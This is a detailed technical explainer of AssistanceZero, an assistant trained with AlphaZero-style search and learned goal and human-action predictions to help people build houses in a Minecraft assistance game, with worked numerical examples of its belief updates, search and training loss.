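Of the policy head's 28 channels, seven are for doing nothing or moving, one is for breaking, ten are for placing and ten are for giving. Doing nothing and moving don't target a particular location in the grid, so the network sums each of those seven channels over all 1,100 locations. This reduces the 30,800 raw outputs to the 23,107 actions counted earlier. The network then sets the probability of every invalid action to zero and rescales the rest.

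Adding up the channels would make a new assistant mostly move around or stand still until it learned to build. If an untrained network gave every raw output the same score, and 200 place and break actions were valid, moving and doing nothing would together account for 7,700 of the 7,900 remaining outputs, or about 97% of the probability.

The value head averages the 64 numbers over all locations and turns the result into a single value estimate. Each of the two players can place at most one correct block per step, so with a discount factor of 0.95 the true value cannot exceed 2/0.05 = 40.

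### A separate belief for each location

Laidlaw and colleagues call the goal head the "reward parameter prediction head". At each location $\ell$, it outputs a probability $p_\ell(b)$ for each of the ten block types $b$, including air, and the ten probabilities add up to one. The head outputs 11,000 probabilities in total. A full belief would need one probability for each of the $10^{576}$ ways to fill the space a house can occupy.

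The saving costs nothing when the planner calculates an immediate reward, because the edit distance is a sum over locations:

$$d(s,\theta) = \sum_\ell d_\ell(s_\ell, \theta_\ell).$$

Here $s_\ell$ is the block at location $\ell$ now and $\theta_\ell$ is the block the goal requires there. The term $d_\ell$ is 0 if the two match, 1 if exactly one of them is air, and 2 if they are different solid blocks. Placing or breaking a block at $\ell$ changes only that one term. Write $r(b)$ for the resulting reward if the goal requires type $b$ there. The expected reward is

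$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_{\theta} p(\theta \mid h)\, r(\theta_\ell) = \sum_{b} p_\ell(b)\, r(b).$$

The sum over all houses becomes a sum over ten block types. This is exact even if the locations depend strongly on one another, provided that the ten probabilities are right. It also holds for a fixed list of actions at different locations, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. An assistant that had to choose its next twenty blocks in advance, without any further observations, would therefore need only the goal head's output.

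The goal head cannot express a choice between whole designs. Suppose the human is equally likely to want a flat roof or a gabled one. In a simple case, the flat roof fills four locations and leaves four others empty, and the gabled roof does the reverse. The correct probability of a block is then one half at all eight locations. The output would be the same if a separate coin flip decided each location. A program that treated these probabilities as independent would give each of the 256 possible combinations the same chance, so the two roofs the human might want would together get less than 1% of the probability.

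A planner like POMCP, which samples a complete hidden state for each simulation, would not work with this belief because it would draw jumbled roofs and then simulate a person trying to build them. The belief would also give wrong estimates for a reward that depended on several locations at once. If the players earned a point only for a complete and correct roof, the flat design would have a one-half chance of being right, but treating the locations as independent would put that chance at 1 in 256.

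The network can still learn that the blocks of a roof go together. After the human places one block of the flat roof, the network processes the longer history and outputs new probabilities for all eight locations. If training has gone well, the probabilities rise towards one for the four flat-roof locations and fall towards zero for the four gabled-roof locations. The network therefore represents the dependence between blocks through how its predictions change with the evidence, even though no single set of predictions contains it. A program that stored only the 11,000 probabilities and applied Bayes' rule to each location separately would update the location the human had just filled and leave the other seven at one half.

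The too-tall wall on the project website is a good case for this. In the clip, Laidlaw and colleagues show an assistant that has built stone walls one block too high. The human breaks one block of the top row, and the assistant then helps break the others. Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant starts with an 80% belief in the taller wall. Suppose also that a person who wants the shorter wall has a 20% chance of breaking such a block on a given step, and a person who wants the taller wall has a 1% chance of doing so by mistake. Once the block is gone, the probability of the taller wall is

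$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.01}{0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.008}{0.048} \approx 17\%.$$

The probability of stone should fall from 80% to 17% along the entire top row. If the network updated each location separately, the probability would stay at 80% everywhere except where the human acted, and the assistant would have no reason to change the rest of the row. The clip shows the assistant's actions, not the goal head's output, but those actions are what one would expect from a network that has learned to treat the row as a unit.

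### When a guess is worth a block

The goal head supplies the probability used in the guessing rule from the first section, $p(b)$, that the goal requires block type $b$ at a given location. Placing type $b$ in an empty location has an expected immediate reward of $2p(b) - 1$. Breaking a block of type $b$ earns −1 if the goal requires $b$ there and +1 otherwise, so its expected immediate reward is $1 - 2p(b)$. Breaking the block therefore has a positive expected immediate reward whenever $p(b) < 1/2$, even if it is unclear what should be there instead.

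Suppose the goal head gives an empty location probabilities of 40% for oak, 35% for stone and 25% for air. Something solid belongs there with 75% probability, but placing oak has an expected reward of −0.2 and placing stone −0.3, so going by immediate reward alone, the assistant should leave the location empty. If the location already contained oak, the assistant should remove it, for an expected reward of +0.2, even though oak is the most likely material. If the human then builds the next stretch of wall in oak and the probability of oak rises to 70%, placing oak in the empty location has an expected reward of +0.4.

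These figures depend on the cost of a wrong material, where Laidlaw and colleagues' main text and appendix disagree. If a wrong type earns $w$ instead of −1, the expected reward for placing $b$ is

$$p(b) - p(\text{air}) + w\,\bigl(1 - p(b) - p(\text{air})\bigr).$$

With $w = -1$, this is the rule above. With $w = 0$, the value given in the appendix, it reduces to $p(b) - p(\text{air})$, so the assistant should place a block whenever its type is more likely than air, even if its probability is below one half. For example, if ten types were almost equally likely and oak were slightly more likely than air, the assistant should place oak.

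Breaking would have to change as well. If placing the wrong type earned 0 and breaking it still earned +1, a player could collect unlimited reward by placing and breaking the same wrong block. The obvious repair is to count the locations that differ from the goal, so that swapping air for a wrong block, or the reverse, earns nothing. Breaking $b$ then has an expected reward of $p(\text{air}) - p(b)$. In the example, the two rules recommend opposite actions every time:

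| Action | Expected reward if a wrong type earns −1 | Expected reward if a wrong type earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Place oak in the empty location | −0.20 | +0.15 |
| Place stone in the empty location | −0.30 | +0.10 |
| Break oak already there | +0.20 | −0.15 |
| Break stone already there | +0.30 | −0.10 |

The figure of −1 is more likely for AssistanceZero. The appendix's remark comes from a passage about a different assistant, trained with the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO, and explains why that assistant needed extra encouragement to place blocks. The folder names in the instructions for *Minecraft Building Assistance Game* are also evidence for −1, but they suggest that the setting is adjustable, and the instructions do not give the value used to train assistants.

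Whichever rule applies, how well the threshold works depends on how accurate the probabilities are. If the goal head gives oak 60% in situations where oak is right 45% of the time, the assistant expects to gain 0.2 per block but loses 0.1 on average. The search compares guessing immediately with walking to an unfinished wall or waiting for the human to show more of the design.

### Predicting a person without seeing the goal

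The search also needs to know what the human might do next. The simulated human in training chooses actions with the blueprint in view, but the human-action head has to predict them without it. The best possible prediction is an average over goals:

$$p(a^H \mid h) = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid h)\, \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta).$$

In the two-roof example, a person who wants the flat roof might have a 60% chance of placing its first block on the next step and a 40% chance of moving. A person who wants the gabled roof might have the same chances of placing that roof's first block or moving. If the two designs are equally likely, the head should give 30% to each roof's first block and 40% to moving. Averaging the probabilities doesn't blend the two roofs into a compromise design.

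The human-action head can do this because the human takes only one action per step, so a list with one probability per action fully describes what the assistant should expect. But the goal specifies all 1,100 locations together, and a separate list for each location leaves out how the blocks depend on one another. Once the search has drawn the flat-roof block as the human's next action, it adds that action to the simulated history, and the next predictions can be based on a flat roof.

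The network predicts the person's next action directly. The alternative is to sample a house from the belief and use a goal-informed model to predict what a person building that house would do, but the goal head cannot supply a belief that produces coherent houses. Direct prediction also lets the network use other information in the history, such as how quickly or carefully the person builds. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a model with memory predicted human players' actions better than one given only the current state, so the history does contain useful information of this kind.

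### When the two predictions disagree

The belief about the goal and the prediction of the human's action ought to fit together. Before the human acts, the assistant's belief should equal the average of the beliefs it might hold afterwards, weighted by the probability of each action:

$$p_\ell(b \mid h) = \sum_{a^H} p(a^H \mid h)\, p_\ell(b \mid h, a^H).$$

If an assistant expected its confidence in oak to rise on average, it should already be more confident in oak. Its current belief should therefore equal the average of its possible beliefs after the human's next action. This holds in the roof example. If the first block shows which roof the human wants and a move gives no information about the roof, the average belief in the flat roof after the human's action is 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, the same as before.

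Nothing in the architecture enforces this. The two heads share a backbone but have separate output layers, and Laidlaw and colleagues train them with separate terms in the loss. Suppose the goal head still gives the two roofs equal probability, but the human-action head gives the flat-roof block 45%, the gabled-roof block 15% and moving 40%. Averaged over the human's possible actions, the assistant's next belief in the flat roof is 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65. The expected reward for placing a flat-roof block is then 0 under the assistant's present belief, but averages +0.3 under its beliefs after the simulated human action.

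Laidlaw and colleagues describe both calculations but prefer to score the assistant's own block with the present belief, because the result then doesn't vary with the human action drawn in each simulation. They argue that the two calculations are equal in expectation. This is true for exact beliefs, but for learned beliefs it is true only to the extent that the head that predicts human actions agrees with the head that predicts the goal. Using the present belief prevents disagreement between the heads from affecting the immediate reward for the assistant's block, but later steps of the simulation still depend on both heads.

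The gap may be modest, because both heads learn from the same episodes and each would minimise its own prediction error by matching the true probabilities, which are consistent with each other. The disagreement should shrink with enough data and a large enough network. However, one term in the loss keeps the goal head close to its earlier predictions, to stop it overfitting to recent houses. The human-action head has no such term, so the two could learn at different speeds. Laidlaw and colleagues report neither the size of the disagreement nor the accuracy of the goal head's probabilities, so the evidence that the disagreement is small enough and the probabilities accurate enough for planning comes from how well the assistant plays.

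## How the search chooses an action

AssistanceZero chooses each action with AlphaZero's tree search, but the assistant doesn't know the reward or what the human will do. The search therefore computes each step's reward from the goal head's probabilities and draws the human's action from the human-action head. It runs only 100 simulations per decision in training and 20 in play, so several design choices are meant to get more out of each simulation.

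### One simulation from start to finish

As in POMCP, each node of the tree is a history, but each branch stands for a pair of actions, one per player. A simulation starts at the root, the real history so far. At each node $h$ it picks the assistant action with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a^R) + c_{\text{PUCT}}\,\pi^\phi(a^R \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a^R)}.$$

This is the PUCT rule, in which $Q$ and $N$ are the average return and the visit count, as before, and $\pi^\phi(a^R \mid h)$ is the probability from the policy head. Laidlaw and colleagues set the constant $c_{\text{PUCT}}$ to 1. The bonus is proportional to the policy head's probability and shrinks each time the search tries the action, so the search may never simulate an action with a very low probability.

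An untried action has no average yet. The search gives it the average of everything that earlier simulations have backed up through the node:

$$Q(h,a^R) = \frac{\sum_b N(h,b)\,Q(h,b)}{\sum_b N(h,b)} \quad \text{if } N(h,a^R)=0.$$

Untried actions therefore all start with the same value, and the policy head's probabilities determine which one the search tries next. The rule also keeps invalid actions out of the tree. Masking sets their probability to zero, so they get no bonus, and their value is an average that can never exceed the value of the best action included in it.

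Before comparing actions, the search rescales $Q$ so that the lowest value seen at the node becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Raw returns in MBAG can in principle reach 40 when there is a whole house to build, and they fall towards zero as the house nears completion. Without rescaling, the same bonus would affect the choice of action much less early in an episode than near the end. However, rescaling also exaggerates small differences. If the first two simulations at a node return 5.00 and 5.01, their rescaled values are 0 and 1.

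After choosing the assistant's action, the search samples a human action $a^H$ from the human-action head's probabilities. The sampled action may be a mistake or an idle step, whereas a chess program looks for its opponent's best move. The search then uses the full rules of the game to compute the next state, and appends that state and both actions to the history to get $h'$. It estimates the reward for this step and repeats the process from $h'$ until it reaches a history that is not in the tree.

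In the expansion stage, the network evaluates the new history and the search stores the outputs of all four heads. The LSTM layers should keep the computation fairly small, because a program can save the network's memory at each node and extend it by one step instead of replaying an episode that may already be a thousand steps long.

The backup stage returns to the root. If the simulation passed through histories $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_k$ and earned estimated rewards $\hat R_0, \dots, \hat R_{k-1}$, the return it records for the action at $h_i$ is

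$$G_i = \sum_{j=i}^{k-1} \gamma^{\,j-i}\hat R_j + \gamma^{\,k-i}\,\hat V^\phi(h_k),$$

where $\hat V^\phi(h_k)$ is the value head's estimate for the new history and $\gamma = 0.95$. Each $Q$ is the plain average of these returns.

After the last simulation, the search turns the visit counts at the root into a policy:

$$\pi^{\text{MCTS}}(a^R \mid h) \propto N(h,a^R)^{1.5}.$$

The exponent slightly raises the probability of choosing the leading action, so a 60–40 split in visits becomes probabilities of about 65% and 35%. The testing command in the instructions for *Minecraft Building Assistance Game* turns on an option that takes the top action instead of sampling, so the exponent has no effect there.

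### Scoring a step without knowing the goal

Laidlaw and colleagues give two ways to estimate the reward for a step, as Equations 3 and 4 of their appendix. The simpler one, called the joint estimate here, scores both players' actions with the belief the assistant would hold after the step:

$$\hat R_{\text{joint}} = \sum_\theta R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)\,\hat p^\phi(\theta \mid h').$$

The other needs a reward that separates into a human part and an assistant part, $R = R^H(s,a^H;\theta) + R^R(s,a^R;\theta)$. This split estimate still uses the later belief for the human's part but goes back to the current belief for the assistant's:

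$$\hat R_{\text{split}} = \sum_\theta R^H(s,a^H;\theta)\,\hat p^\phi(\theta \mid h') + \sum_\theta R^R(s,a^R;\theta)\,\hat p^\phi(\theta \mid h).$$

Laidlaw and colleagues treat MBAG's reward as the sum of separate rewards for each player's action, which is nearly true. It fails when both players place the right block at the same location on the same step, because the edit distance falls by only one but the separate rewards add up to two.

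With exact beliefs, the estimates agree on average. Only the human's action carries news about $\theta$, and the beliefs $p(\theta \mid h')$ that could follow it average out to the current belief $p(\theta \mid h)$, as the previous section explained. Since $R^R$ doesn't depend on $a^H$, multiplying both beliefs by it and summing over goals gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{a^H}\!\left[\sum_\theta R^R(s,a^R;\theta)\,p(\theta \mid h')\right] = \sum_\theta R^R(s,a^R;\theta)\,p(\theta \mid h).$$

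This is the law of total expectation: the average of the expected rewards after new information arrives equals the expected reward before it arrives. The left side is the assistant's part of the joint estimate, and the right side is its part of the split estimate.

The same step fails when scoring the human's action, because that action is evidence about the goal. Suppose a wall is equally likely to be oak or stone, and a person who never makes mistakes places an oak block. The belief from before the action gives oak a 50% chance of being right, so the expected reward is 0. The belief from after the action gives the correct reward, +1. A planner that used the earlier belief would assign no value to the person's building and no loss to getting in the way.

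The earlier roof example showed that learned beliefs need not average out as exact ones do. For placing block type $b$ at an empty location $\ell$, the average difference between the joint and split estimates is

$$2\left(\sum_{a^H}\hat p^\phi(a^H \mid h)\,\hat p^\phi_\ell(b \mid h') - \hat p^\phi_\ell(b \mid h)\right),$$

which came to 0.3 in that example. Extra simulations don't reduce the difference, because it is a bias. Nor is it obvious which estimate is closer to the truth. If the human-action head has noticed something the goal head missed, the joint estimate benefits from it, and if the human-action head is the one at fault, the joint estimate inherits the error.

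Learned beliefs could also go wrong in a second way, which Laidlaw and colleagues don't discuss. The network's input records who last changed each location. In training, a competent assistant mostly places blocks when it has good evidence for them, so its blocks are right more often than chance. This pattern wouldn't help a network with perfect memory, which would already have that evidence. A network with imperfect memory might learn to treat an assistant's block as evidence that the block belongs there. An imagined oak block would then raise the belief in oak, and the joint estimate would score the block higher partly because the search had imagined placing it. The split estimate avoids this problem for the immediate reward because it scores the block with the belief from before it appeared, but the value head's estimate at $h'$ could still be too high for the same reason.

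### Seven simulations at an unfinished wall

In a small example, the assistant stands within reach of an empty location in a wall that is equally likely to be all oak or all stone. On each step, the human has a 60% chance of placing a block elsewhere in the wall, which reveals the material, and a 40% chance of moving. The policy head assigns 50% probability to placing oak, 30% to waiting and 20% to stepping out of reach. To keep the arithmetic short, only rewards from this location count, and the value head is exactly right.

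If the assistant waits and the human reveals the material, the value is 1, for one correct block on the next step. If the assistant has stepped away, it has to walk back first and the value is 0.95. If the assistant has placed oak and the wall turns out to be oak, nothing remains to earn. If the wall is stone, the assistant can break the oak for +1 and place stone for another +1 a step later, so the value is 1.95. If the human only moves, the value is about 0.92 in all three cases. (After placing oak, the assistant can remove it at no expected cost and go back to waiting.)

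Under the split estimate, placing oak has an immediate reward of $2 \times 0.5 - 1 = 0$. The other two actions also earn 0, so each recorded return is 0.95 times the value. The human's actions in the table are one possible set of random draws.

| Simulation | PUCT scores: oak / wait / step away | Action tried | Human's simulated action | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | none: the network evaluates the root | – | – |
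| 2 | tied | place oak | places stone | 1.85 |
| 3 | 0.25 / 0.30 / 0.20 | wait | places oak | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.35 / 0.21 / 0.78 | place oak | places oak | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.79 / 0.77 / 0.85 | step away | moves | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.83 / 0.81 / 0.67 | place oak | moves | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.77 / 0.85 / 0.70 | wait | places stone | 0.95 |

The printed formulas don't define the first choice, because with no visits every bonus is zero and there is no average to use instead. The example breaks the tie by choosing the most probable action, which is an inference. Using the first simulation on the root is also an inference. It fits a remark in the instructions for *Minecraft Building Assistance Game* that a search with one simulation samples directly from the policy network.

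Before simulation 4, the returns are 1.85 for oak and 0.95 for waiting, which rescale to 1 and 0. Stepping away, which is still untried, gets the average of these rescaled values, 0.5. With two visits in total, the bonus for oak is $0.5 \times \sqrt{2}/2 = 0.35$, so its score is 1.35. In the simulation, the human's next block is oak and the return is 0. Oak's average return drops to 0.93, about level with the others.

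The final visit counts are 3, 2 and 1. Raising them to the power 1.5 and normalizing gives probabilities of 58%, 31% and 11%, close to the starting probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The exact expected returns are 0.905 for placing oak, 0.919 for waiting and 0.891 for stepping away. Waiting is therefore the best action, but its advantage is far too small to detect with seven simulations.

Laidlaw and colleagues prefer the split estimate because it has less variance. This is true for the reward alone, because placing oak scores 0 every time, while the joint estimate would give +1, −1 or 0 depending on the human's simulated action. But the search compares the reward plus the discounted value, and the noise in the returns for oak raises the question of whether the split estimate also reduces the variance of that sum. The reward and the value move in opposite directions here, since a block that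 turns out to be right has already earned its point, while a wrong one leaves more to earn later.

| Human's simulated action | Probability | Return with the joint estimate | Return with the split estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places oak | 30% | 1 + 0 = 1.00 | 0 + 0 = 0.00 |
| Places stone | 30% | −1 + 1.85 = 0.85 | 0 + 1.85 = 1.85 |
| Moves | 40% | 0 + 0.87 = 0.87 | 0 + 0.87 = 0.87 |
| Average | | 0.905 | 0.905 |
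| Standard deviation | | 0.06 | 0.72 |

The averages match, as the proof requires, but the split estimate makes the return more than ten times as noisy. The search would need to try placing oak about 2,500 times before the standard error of its average fell to the size of the gap between placing oak and waiting, compared with about 20 times under the joint estimate. The split estimate makes the return less noisy only when $\operatorname{Var}(r) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(r, \gamma V)$ is positive, where $r$ is the assistant's reward under the joint estimate and $V$ is the value at $h'$. Here the sum is negative because the covariance is strongly negative.

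This result assumes that the value head is exact. If the value head couldn't detect the difference one block makes, it would return the same number in every row. The split estimate would then have no noise, and the joint estimate would have a standard deviation of 0.77. The trained value head has to summarize an entire house in a single number, so it probably falls between these two cases. Laidlaw and colleagues don't report the variance or compare assistants trained with each estimate, so it is unclear which estimate suits MBAG better.

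### Getting more out of few simulations

The example had three actions, but a real decision may have a few hundred valid ones, and PUCT works poorly when many of them are individually improbable. Suppose the policy head gives 40% to placing blocks, spread evenly over 100 valid placements (0.4% each), 8% to each of the six moves and 12% to doing nothing. If all values are equal, PUCT tries the moves and the no-op a total of 143 times before any placement's score matches theirs. A search of 100 simulations would therefore never try placing a block, although placing is the most likely kind of action.

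Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this with bi-level action selection. The search first picks a type of action, such as placing, breaking or moving up, by applying the PUCT rule to totals for each type. If the type is placing or breaking, it then applies the rule again to pick one action of that type. In the example above, the rule now uses the full 40% for placing, and the search chooses placing nine times in its first 17 choices.

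The paper describes the totals as sums of the probabilities, values and visit counts. For the values, this probably means an average weighted by visits, because a plain sum would favour placing just for containing many actions. With averaging, though, if one placement is excellent and the first few the search tries are poor, the poor ones lower the score of the whole type, and the search may stop trying placements before it finds the good one. To prevent this, the policy head has to rank the good placement high enough for the search to try it early.

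In training, the search also adds random noise to the policy head's probabilities at the root, so that it sometimes tries actions to which the network gives low probabilities. The noise comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of probabilities that add up to one. Its parameter, $\alpha$, controls how even those probabilities are. *Hyperparameter Choice as Search Bias* notes that $\alpha$ is the only AlphaZero setting that changes from game to game, because it is easy to adjust to the number of available moves. A single value would suit MBAG poorly, since the search chooses among nine types of action in one stage and perhaps hundreds of actions in the next.

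Laidlaw and colleagues therefore use a noise level of 0.25 for the type and 10 divided by the number of valid actions for the specific action. If both figures are values of $\alpha$, as they appear to be, the noise for the type is about as concentrated as an even split among two or three of the nine types. With 200 valid placements, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and the noise is about as concentrated as an even split among ten of them. This pushes the search towards a few unfamiliar placements, few enough for it to test. Noise spread evenly over all 200 would raise each placement's probability too little to affect the search.

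*Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* objects to this way of exploring. It argues that some of AlphaZero's mechanisms work poorly with few simulations, and that searching with noisy probabilities doesn't guarantee a better policy than the network's own. It proposes using random numbers to sample a set of distinct actions at the root, then reusing those numbers to help choose the best one. The objection partly applies to AssistanceZero, which uses 100 simulations in training compared with AlphaZero's 800. The testing command for MBAG turns the noise off, so during testing the noise can do harm only through its effect on what the network has learned.

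The simulation budgets are small because computing time is limited. Each simulation normally needs one pass through the network. Training covers 500 rounds of 64 steps in each of 256 parallel games, or about 8.2 million decisions. At 100 simulations per decision, that takes over 800 million passes. In play, the assistant has to keep up with a person, so Laidlaw and colleagues chose 20 simulations, which is roughly what an NVIDIA GeForce 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2017, can run in real time alongside Minecraft. For machines without a graphics card, the code's instructions suggest a single simulation, which means no search.

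### What waiting is worth

The goal head produces a new belief at every simulated history, so the search can account for what the assistant will learn. In the wall example, waiting has an immediate reward of 0 but still scores higher than guessing, because the value head assigns a higher value to histories in which the human has shown the material. If the search used only the belief at the root, it would never choose waiting over a guess that is more likely right than wrong.

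The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a single block. Let $\rho$ be the chance on each step that the human reveals the material. An assistant that waits can place the right block one step after the reveal, which is worth

$$g = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k \rho(1-\rho)^{k-1} = \frac{\gamma\rho}{1-\gamma(1-\rho)}$$

on average. An assistant that guesses now, with probability $q$ of being right, earns +1 if it is right. If it is wrong, it earns −1 now and later recovers +1 for breaking the block and +1 for replacing it, for a total of $-1 + (1+\gamma)g$. Guessing and waiting are equally good when

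$$q = \frac{1-\gamma g}{2-(1+\gamma)g}.$$

| Chance of a reveal on each step | Value of waiting ($g$) | Probability needed to justify a guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50% |
| 5% | 0.49 | 51% |
| 20% | 0.79 | 54% |
| 60% | 0.92 | 61% |
| 100% | 0.95 | 66% |

The one-half rule for immediate reward is therefore exact only when the human will never settle whether the block is correct. The sooner the human is likely to settle it, the surer the assistant should be before it guesses. The same threshold applies to a block already in place, so an assistant that expects an answer soon should remove a block it is only 55% sure of. The calculation assumes that the assistant has no other work. If it does, the time needed to correct a wrong block is another reason not to guess.

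The human reveals the design by building, so the assistant can learn about it while walking to the next wall or digging out soil. The assistant could also place a block it is unsure about to see whether the human removes it. The tree can represent this plan because the human-action head can predict the removal and the goal head can update on it, but the plan needs at least three steps to be useful: the placement, the removal and the assistant's response.

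Three steps ahead is deep for a search with 20 simulations. The tree branches on the human's action as well as the assistant's, so repeating an assistant action often leads to a new history, which ends the simulation. If the human has ten equally likely actions and the search tries one assistant action ten times, it reaches 6.5 different histories on average, and only 3.5 of the ten simulations get past the first step. The discount still leaves some weight on blocks 20 steps away. Nearly all the assistant's information about the steps between the end of the search and that point has to come from the value head, which learns from the rewards that followed similar histories.

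In the foundation clip from Laidlaw and colleagues, the human's outline takes far more steps than a search of this size can simulate. If the assistant is holding back for the sake of the outline, it must be relying mostly on the value head's estimates and the policy head's probabilities, with the search making small corrections. This fits the finding, discussed later, that the trained assistant plays about as well with its search switched off.

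POMCP fixes one sampled goal for each simulation, so its simulated person would pursue a definite house throughout. AssistanceZero never samples a goal. It draws the human's actions one at a time, each conditioned on the simulated history so far. With exact predictions, both methods generate the same futures, because

$$\sum_\theta p(\theta \mid h)\prod_{i=1}^{k} \pi_H(a^H_i \mid s_i,\theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(a^H_i \mid h_i),$$

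where $h_1 = h$ and each later $h_i$ includes the human actions drawn before it. The left side picks a goal and then simulates a person who has it, and the right side predicts one action after another.

With learned predictions, the simulated person's apparent goal can change partway through a simulation. Suppose that after an oak block, the human-action head still gives each later block in an all-oak wall a 10% chance of being stone. A five-block wall that begins with oak would then stay oak in only $0.9^4$, or 66%, of simulations. POMCP would keep the wall consistent every time because it samples one goal for the whole simulation. Such errors build up with depth, so they have a limited effect in a search that rarely gets more than a few steps ahead. The advantage of learned predictions is that AssistanceZero doesn't need a supply of complete candidate houses and can score each imagined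 block against the whole belief, rather than against the one sampled house that POMCP would use.

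## Training the assistant with a simulated human

AssistanceZero trains on about 8.2 million steps of play with a partner who knows the goal. The simulated players complete about as much of a house in 20 minutes as in a full 1,500-step episode, which suggests that each step takes about 0.8 seconds. At that speed, people would need about 1,800 hours to provide that much play. Laidlaw and colleagues instead recorded five people over 18 games, used the recordings to build a simulated human, and trained the assistant with it.

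### The training loop

Training runs for 500 rounds. In each round, each of 256 games advances by 64 steps and then pauses, which gives 16,384 new steps in total. The assistant chooses its actions with the 100-simulation search described above, while the simulated human can see the blueprint when choosing its actions. When a game ends, a new one starts with a newly sampled house.

Each 64-step fragment goes into a replay buffer, a store of recent play that holds 262,144 steps, or the last 16 rounds. The program then draws 65,536 steps from the buffer, adjusts the network's weights to fit them better, and resumes the games with the updated network. It uses each step four times on average before newer play replaces it. Reusing steps saves a lot of computing time, because each new one takes a full search to produce.

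If all 256 games started together, the first rounds would contain only foundations, so Laidlaw and colleagues randomize the length of each game's first episode. The games are then soon at different stages of building. They also vary where the human starts. The example commands in the instructions for *Minecraft Building Assistance Game* load a checkpoint numbered 2,000. If that number counts training rounds, the released assistant may have trained for longer than the 500 rounds in the paper.

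### Five things to learn at once

The network learns by reducing a loss with five terms. For a sequence of $n$ steps, with the weights that Laidlaw and colleagues used, the loss is

$$\begin{aligned} L(\phi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[\, & D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{\text{MCTS}}_t \,\|\, \pi^\phi(\cdot \mid h_t)\big) + 0.01\,\big(\hat V^\phi(h_t) - G_t\big)^2 - 3\log \hat p^\phi(\theta \mid h_t) \\ & + \lambda_{\text{prev}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat p^\phi(\theta \mid h_t) \,\|\, \hat p_t(\theta)\big) - \log \hat p^\phi(a^H_t \mid h_t)\Big]. \end{aligned}$$

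$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. $G_t$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ onwards, and $\hat p_t(\theta)$ is the goal belief the network output when it originally played the step.

| Term | Output it trains | Target | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Policy head | The action probabilities from the search | 1 |
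| Value | Value head | The discounted reward that followed | 0.01 |
| Goal | Goal head | The true house | 3 |
| Previous belief | Goal head | The goal head's own earlier prediction | Rises from 0 to 30 |
| Human action | Human-action head | What the simulated human did next | 1 |

The policy and value terms come from AlphaZero. The value term has a small weight because it squares errors that can be large. If the estimate is off by 10, the weighted loss is 1. The goal and human-action terms grow as the network gives less probability to the right answer. If the goal head gives stone a 20% probability at a location where the goal has stone, the loss there is $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$ before weighting. At 80%, it falls to 0.22.

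The loss uses the true goal $\theta$, which is the house to be built. The goal term treats $\theta$ as the correct answer, and the value term uses it to compute the rewards. During a game, the assistant's network receives only the history, so it can learn from $\theta$ only through changes to its weights after the steps are over. Training therefore requires a recorded goal for every game, but the assistant doesn't need to be given the goal when it works with a real person.

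Laidlaw and colleagues don't describe how they handle missing rewards in the value target. The formula adds up rewards to the end of the episode, but a game pauses after a 64-step fragment, before most of those rewards exist. This hardly matters for the first step of a fragment, where rewards after the pause have at most 4% of the total weight, but for the last step they have 95%. The usual solution is to replace the missing rewards with the value head's estimate at the end of the fragment.

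### The simulated human and the human-action head

Training uses two models of the human. The simulated human acts in the game world as the assistant's partner. It has access to the blueprint, and its weights stay fixed while the assistant learns. The human-action head is one output of the assistant's network, and it supplies the human's moves only inside the search, without access to the blueprint. Training updates this head every round.

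The search can't use the simulated human in place of the head that predicts the human's actions. The simulated human needs the real blueprint to choose an action, so its choices would reveal the house's design to the search. An assistant trained that way would rely on this leaked information and perform poorly with a real person, whose next moves it can't look up.

Suppose the blueprint calls for an oak wall, and the head assigns a 30% probability to the human placing oak next and 30% to stone. The simulated human places oak, so the loss for that step is $-\ln 0.3 = 1.20$, and training raises the probability of oak a little. In other games that start the same way, the wall is stone, and training raises the probability of stone instead. The head's predictions settle near the average over goals, which the search needs.

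When a person plays in place of the simulated human, the head's weights stay fixed. The head has learned to predict only the simulated human. Its memory of the current game may help it adjust to a slow or careless builder, but only if the simulated human sometimes built in a similar way.

### The risk of memorizing houses

Laidlaw and colleagues found that the goal head tends to overfit to the houses it has seen most recently. This may be because the buffer contains few different houses. A game that runs its full 1,500 steps lasts more than 23 rounds, so the 256 games together introduce only about 11 new houses per round. The buffer holds 1,024 consecutive steps from each game, or 262,144 in total, but these steps come from only about 430 houses, each with one right answer. The goal head can therefore reduce its loss by learning that a certain corner block belongs to a certain house, which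 is useless for a house it has never seen.

The previous-belief term limits this. It penalizes the goal head for moving away from the prediction it made when it first processed the same history, before it trained on the outcome of that step. The term's weight starts at 0, when the predictions are poor and should change quickly, and rises steadily to 30, ten times the weight on the true house.

A single location shows how strong the restraint becomes. Suppose the head originally gave oak and stone 50% each, and the blueprint says stone. If training could fit this step alone, the goal term would push the probability of stone towards 100%. With the penalty at its final weight, the probability $q$ that minimizes the two terms together satisfies

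$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{3}{30\,q},$$

which gives $q \approx 55\%$. Repeating the step many times can't push the belief any further. The stored predictions get newer as fresh games replace old ones, so patterns that hold across many houses can still build up over the rounds.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant without this penalty and another without the LSTM layers, which give the network its memory.

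| Version | Goal completed (%) | Human actions | Assistant's share of the goal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AssistanceZero | 77.5 ± 3.2 | 154 ± 9 | 25.2 ± 4.6 |
| No previous-belief penalty | 76.8 ± 2.6 | 167 ± 10 | 18.1 ± 5.1 |
| No LSTM | 69.0 ± 3.6 | 192 ± 11 | −0.6 ± 5.2 |

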